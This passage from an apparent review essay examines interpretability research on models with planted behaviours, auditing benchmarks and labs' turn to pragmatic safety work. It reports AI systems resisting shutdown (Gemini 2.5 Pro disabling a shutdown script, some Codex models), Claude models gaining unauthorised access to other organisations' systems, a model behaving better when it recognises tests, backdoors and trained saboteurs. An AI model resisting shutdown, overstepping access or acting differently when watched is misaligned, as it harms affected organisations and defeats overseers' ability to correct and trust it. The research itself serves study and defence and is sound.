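The most successful tool had the target model continue plain text. It worked in more than 80% of runs with models trained on documents, and much less often with those trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this difference fits the format of the training. A tool may therefore score well because it suits the way a behaviour was planted, even if it would not suit a behaviour that arose another way.

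In *AuditBench*, the test models also shaped the tools in a small way. To save time, the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training against admitting their behavior. The interpretability tools did worst, compared with chat alone, on models with the stronger training. Those models were harder to audit in general, so the tuning may not be the cause, but it could have contributed.

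### Readable traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour may be easy to find because the training that produced it was so narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 planted-behaviour models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each one, they calculated

difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

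at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web passages. The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, so a model that had learned only when to show it should have had little reason to represent it there. Yet when the researchers converted the differences into words, the words often gave the subject away. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

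An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, asking each at most five questions. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that reads these traces could therefore do very well on models with planted behaviours but find nothing in a model that developed a fault during broad training.

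Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they found the direction in which the fine-tuned and original models' activations differed, and replaced the fine-tuned model's value along it with the original model's. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the planted documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much during fine-tuning that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

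Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten planted ones made a considerable difference. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade given for naming the general subject. But one of the three models also learned the planted facts much less well. A weaker behaviour may be harder to detect, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of broader training from that of a weaker behaviour.

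### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues tried to separate them by building models that show a behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. The current version of their study covers 61 models, up from 54 in an earlier version presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. They planted three harmless quirks: the false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

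The models come from seven training methods. The integrated method adds examples of the quirk to a late stage of the model's original training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. The other six fine-tune a finished model on pairs of answers, transcripts or documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Three quirks, two base models and seven methods give 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data.

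The comparison requires models that show the behaviour to a similar degree. If one training method produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of its replies about war, and another produces a model that does so in 30%, an interpretability method may work better on the first only because the habit is stronger. *AuditBench* did not control for this. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount and speed of training until the models with each quirk showed it at similar rates, measured on 435 prompts. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the rates were 75–81% for submarines, 23–31% for cakes and 9–15% for Italian food.

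They also checked that the models rarely showed the quirk in unrelated conversations, and that an AI investigator could not guess it from ordinary replies. The submarine models trained on documents failed the second check on OLMo, so the researchers left these models out of the main results. They then tried to find the quirks with four methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
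- Activation steering adds the before-and-after difference to the model's activations, and an AI investigator guesses the quirk from the altered replies.
- The logit lens converts the difference into words, and the score is the probability it gives to words related to the quirk.
- The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent things.

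The OLMo submarine models show how far the scores can spread. These are the logit lens results at the model's last layer:

| Training method | Replies that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Pairs of answers, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Pairs of answers alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

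The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, although the lowest-scoring model mentions submarines slightly more often. The ranking also depends on the layer. One layer earlier, the model trained on transcripts alone has the lowest score of the five, at 0.003.

The integrated models had the lowest or almost the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with every quirk. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard to interpret, and the order changed with the quirk, the interpretability method and sometimes the base model. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the spread, though the researchers checked this only for cakes. Generating the submarine data in a different way made those models harder to interpret.

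Adding unrelated data worked reliably for Minder's team but not here. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially reduced the success rate in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The matching may explain part of the disagreement, because Minder's team let the behaviour weaken as it added other text. But the studies also used different training and detection methods, so the matching is unlikely to be the only reason.

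Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's replies. Each student started from the other base model, and the researchers again matched how often it showed the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original trained models but only 16.3% of the time in their students. The students' rate still depended on how the teacher was trained, at 28.9% for students of models trained on transcripts and 5.6% for students of those trained on pairs of answers. One possible explanation for the drop from the original models to their students is that the invented training data have an unnatural style, which affects the teacher in ways that its replies do not pass on.

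Szablewski and colleagues conclude that these results cast "substantial doubt" on whether current planted-behaviour models are valid stand-ins for models with natural faults. The evidence is very strong for a narrower conclusion, that a method's score on one such model is a poor guide to its score on another, even one with the same quirk at the same strength. It is less clear which score is realistic. The integrated method resembles ordinary training more closely, but nobody knows how readable a natural fault would be, and a low score is not necessarily more realistic. The models were also small and their quirks trivial. Szablewski and colleagues also suspect that models with matching rates may still behave differently in ways the study did not measure.

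### The mouse inflammation dispute

Medical researchers have argued for longer about whether artificial cases resemble natural ones. They can quickly produce a standard form of a disease in mice by changing a gene or injuring healthy animals, but the result may not resemble the human disease.

In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared gene activity in patients who had severe burns, other serious injuries or a reaction to a bacterial toxin with gene activity in mice that had been given similar conditions. For the genes whose activity had changed significantly in the patients, the match with changes in the corresponding mouse genes was close to random, with an R² between 0.0 and 0.1, where 1 is perfect. The paper's title says that the mouse responses "poorly mimic" the human diseases.

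In 2014 Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and published the opposite conclusion under nearly the same title, with "greatly" in place of "poorly". They considered only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68, and 77 to 93% of the genes had changed in the same direction.

The two sets of figures use different scales, since an R² of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, but the more important difference is the choice of genes. A gene that responds in patients but not in mice counts as a mismatch in the 2013 analysis and is excluded from the 2014 one. The 2014 analysis gives good evidence that genes that respond in both species tend to change in the same direction. But identifying those genes requires the patients' data, so a researcher who had studied only the mice could not have known which responses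 were shared.

Interpretability researchers have almost no examples of natural faults whose causes they already understand. They would need a collection of these to learn which results carry over from faults deliberately trained into models to faults that arise naturally.

### What would make a better test

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many ways, matching and reporting how strongly the models show the behaviour, and never treating one model's result as meaningful by itself. Their advice is close to what Hubinger's team proposed in 2023, but they support it with measurements.

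A good test model should also be normal in other respects. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked whether models with planted behaviours had kept their general knowledge, their ability to hold a conversation and their natural style of reasoning, and found that some had not. In one published collection, models had learned to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. One of them, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", could no longer explain a decision when asked. An auditor who questioned it would fail because of this damage, even if questioning works well on ordinary models.

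The same researchers reanalysed 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Other differences between the models could account for some of this, but it suggests that careless construction can make a method look worse as well as better. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the planted model's weights with those of the original:

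new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

Here q is between 0 and 1. A lower q restores more of the model's ordinary abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers still have to measure both.

Tests also need models with no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who reports a fault in every model would get a perfect score. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The test was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

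### The case for an imperfect answer

Defenders of planted-behaviour models reply that an imperfect known answer is better than none. Without one, researchers can judge an explanation only by how plausible it looks, and some interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks. Easy tests can also rule methods out, because a method that misses a fault with obvious traces in an otherwise normal model gives researchers little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success on an easy test is much weaker evidence than failure, and most of the criticism concerns claims that rest on such successes. Minder's team, whose results did a lot to start the criticism, remained optimistic about using these models under harder and more realistic conditions.

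How much the flaws matter also depends on what the models are used for. The post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* checked several published collections for damage. It drew the reply that an exaggerated quirk is a problem for a test of auditing but not for a study of how narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour. That kind of study needs the behaviour to exist, but whether it is hard to find matters less.

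There is some evidence that tools tested on planted behaviours can find natural ones. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found habits in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. But this agent worked by talking to the models, and nobody has yet shown that a method that reads their activations can also go from finding planted behaviours to finding natural ones.

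## What researchers say about choosing and leaving small models

Some researchers who built the field's standard cases have publicly explained why they chose small models, and some have since explained why they moved on. Their essays and talks are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but weaker evidence of what caused their choices. People don't always know what drew them to a problem, and many of these statements also try to persuade readers to adopt an approach.

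### The case for starting small

Olah and his colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that interpretability could be a natural science, in which researchers examine a network much as early biologists examined cells under a microscope. They wanted to study pieces small enough for rigorous tests. Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, so the claim can be proved wrong. But a claim about one circuit covers much less than a claim about the whole model's behaviour.

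This was an argument for studying small parts of a network, even if the network was large. InceptionV1 was a real image classifier. Cammarata describes the field's first approach as "rapid normal science on the network itself", which meant looking directly at neurons and circuits and running experiments on them.

Very small networks became more important when researchers turned to language models. In 2021 a group at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which analysed transformers with at most two layers. The group wanted to understand much larger ones. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, the group observed that people routinely discover new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, even years after training. It hoped to reverse-engineer such models, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program, and perhaps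 to anticipate safety problems in systems not yet built.

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, who had worked on the framework, turned this approach into a list of 200 open problems for newcomers. One category covered toy language models, which are trained on ordinary text, like larger models, but have only a few layers. Nanda accepted that nobody ultimately needs to understand these models. He thought they were worth studying because they leave less room for complicated behaviour between input and output, because some of their circuits might recur in larger models, as induction heads had, and because researchers could use them to learn which methods work.

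The problems were specific enough to start on immediately. *Toy language models*, a page from an online tracker of the list, includes these:

- How completely can you reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model? This is easier than in a deeper model because the neuron's output adds directly to the scores for the next token.
- Can you find polysemantic neurons in Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that activate each neuron most?
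- Run the models on text with interesting patterns, look for tokens they predict very well, and work out how they do it.

Some evidence suggests that people took up the list. Two public trackers have columns for existing work on each problem and for who is working on it now. The trackers indicate interest, but they don't show how many problems anyone solved or whether newcomers would otherwise have worked on bigger models. Parts of the list also became outdated quickly. Nanda later added a note to the superposition section warning that work on sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems mattered.

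### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

Nanda went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and his views changed. Robert Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast by saying that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They were disappointed by the progress towards it, both their own and other people's. The obstacles they listed included superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes one. Existing methods also struggled with newer models, which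 reason at length, use tools and choose their words partly at random. The team still considered full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and did not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

The people making this argument knew the standard cases unusually well. Nanda had led the modular addition study, Arthur Conmy had helped find the indirect object circuit, and Bilal Chughtai, another of the eight, had led the first study of networks that combine permutations.

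They proposed starting from a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. Researchers would then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. They used the difference as a steering vector and subtracted it from the model's activations. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

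That result calls for caution, because the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. The team was impressed by how little the method required. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts.

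The team was equally critical of how it had measured progress. For much of 2024 it had tried to improve the trade-off between how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations and how few features it uses. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given a day after the essay appeared, Nanda recalled the measure's appeal: "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". He said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tested autoencoders on practical tasks, including the comparison with probes that led it to give autoencoders lower priority.

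For open-ended work, the team recommended settings that resemble future systems, such as real cases of deception or the computations of models that reason step by step. It explicitly left out toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours, because researchers could too easily study "weird quirks that will not generalise". Projects on these models could still be excellent, but the team would want a more convincing reason for them.

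Sometimes the new approach is to read what a model writes rather than examine its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with such a prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

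One reader replied that requiring researchers to plan for impact steers them away from the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team conceded that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they expected the field to do too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

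### The case for understanding simpler systems completely

Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected AGI to differ greatly from current models, and argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

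Gao's evidence that full understanding is getting closer is a comparison with the indirect object circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, while Wang's team averaged over sentences like those in the task. The parts left out therefore contributed less to the performance of Gao's circuits.

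Gao acknowledges that this comparison favours Gao's method in one respect. Wang's team had to explain a model that OpenAI had already trained, whereas Gao's team trained new ones designed to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models, and hopes to work up from an interpretable GPT-1 to an interpretable GPT-2. In this plan, these models from 2018 and 2019 are steps towards understanding later ones.

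Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs measurable feedback, but wants to measure understanding itself. One test replaces activations with values simulated from an explanation, as Goodfire later did with neurons. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers use weaker ones. This discourages rigour, because a more rigorous result can look no more impressive than an earlier, looser one. Gao thinks the field should reward rigour more.

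One commenter thought that no human could keep all the details of a large model in mind. The commenter also thought that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer had made even a partial version of Gao's goal look harder in practice. Another wanted to return to one-layer models and understand them fully before moving to models with two and four layers.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about simple models. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) note in *Milking a spherical cow* that biologists tend to prefer data-based models that make specific, testable predictions. Physicists, though, have learned a great deal from models that simplify almost everything.

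Researchers also use simple systems because they need known answers to test their methods against. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of an old microprocessor running video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some seemed necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. Engineers know that the chip has no transistors dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, so the result was misleading. A similar claim about a brain region or a large language model would be harder to check.

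But researchers do not necessarily know how a small network works. For years they disputed how the modular addition network works, and some of the tiny networks in AlgZoo remain unexplained. Researchers know the answer when they build the mechanism themselves, as with Tracr, and know part of it when they plant a behaviour, which they can do in a model with 70 billion parameters. The argument from known answers therefore supports using artificial test cases more than small ones.

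### Anthropic turns to present safety work

A year after the exchange between DeepMind and Gao, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, some of it at a higher level than individual components.

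Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need methods that read activations directly.

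Lindsey's other main reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that affected real people and systems, and somebody has to explain why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million and found no others as serious.

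Investigators judging such a case want to know whether the model believed it was in a simulation. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Studying a toy model could not answer that question about Claude, but researchers might first use one to show that a method for answering it works.

The Anthropic and DeepMind teams both moved towards current safety problems, but for partly conflicting reasons. In 2025 the DeepMind team had found models' written reasoning surprisingly informative and advised researchers to try reading it before anything complicated. By late 2026 Lindsey was worried that it was becoming less informative, which makes access to a model's internals more valuable. Both positions could be right, since the models had changed in between.

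### Were researchers misled, or did the problems change?

Both companies had already studied larger models before they changed direction. DeepMind researchers studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2023, and Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The two teams moved away from the goal of complete understanding, which small models had made look achievable.

Researchers' explanations mostly support the view that the problems changed. According to the DeepMind team, researchers had for years discussed models that behave differently when tested, but saw almost no examples before 2025. Hidden goals and attempts to cheat also became easier to study as models improved. Lindsey gives recent incidents and measurements as reasons, which could hardly have influenced the team's earlier plans.

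The standard cases still seem to have had some influence. The reconstruction measure that DeepMind's team worked on in 2024 made most sense if the account in *Toy Models of Superposition* was right, so this standard case may have helped lead the team to the method that later disappointed it. But even without it, self-repair, long chains of reasoning and tool use would have been obstacles to the old goal.

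The indirect object circuit may also have made complete understanding look less achievable, and so encouraged people to leave the approach that produced this standard example. Its backup and negative heads were early, well-known examples of the complications that the DeepMind team and Gao's commenter mention. The circuit's influence is hard to measure because researchers have seen some compensation in other models too.

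In his talk, Nanda came close to blaming the field's habits. He said interpretability had become "pretty anchored on some narrow theories of change", such as reverse-engineering a model so completely that one could rule out deception. His remark is about the field's attachment to a goal, and it does not show that the results on GPT-2 small or modular addition led researchers to adopt that goal. The 2021 framework had stated a version of it before either result existed.

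Company interests and access to models may also affect which models researchers study. AI companies benefit from research that helps them release models safely and explain incidents to the public. The DeepMind team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has considerable freedom. Both teams can also study new models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. An academic group without that access could agree with every argument for working on the latest models and still use GPT-2 small.

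### The next set of standard cases

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 already has some of the features of an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Nanda used it to open both the essay and the talk. In this work, a good problem is one that matters for safety and appears in a current model, and a good solution is the simplest method that produces a measurable effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also discusses Anthropic's 2025 auditing game several times, but acknowledges that the suspicious training documents made it an imperfect test.

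Other researchers have begun to reuse a similar set of cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their neuron methods on models with three kinds of planted fault: backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears; emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This useful safety result depended on a shared benchmark and on models that anyone could download.

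The number of people working this way is uncertain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The category is broad, since it lists the philosopher David Chalmers among its names.

These tasks can distort research in the same way as the old ones. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a task could differ from what they care about, and to replace it when it does. Some critics worry more broadly that if every interpretability method has to beat simple alternatives on an immediate task, work that improves understanding but not the score may disappear.

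The new cases have better safeguards in some ways. Researchers choose them because the behaviour matters, which was never true of modular addition. The DeepMind team also urges people to look for neglected settings. New models come out so often that none is likely to remain the standard for as long as GPT-2 small has.

A drawback of fast turnover is that it leaves other people less time to recheck a shared case, the way they rechecked modular addition. Outsiders cannot recheck the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all because its weights are secret, so they cannot test whether the steering vector revealed misbehaviour or caused it. Researchers can instead train open models to recognise tests and study those, as one group has, but then they are again studying behaviour they planted.
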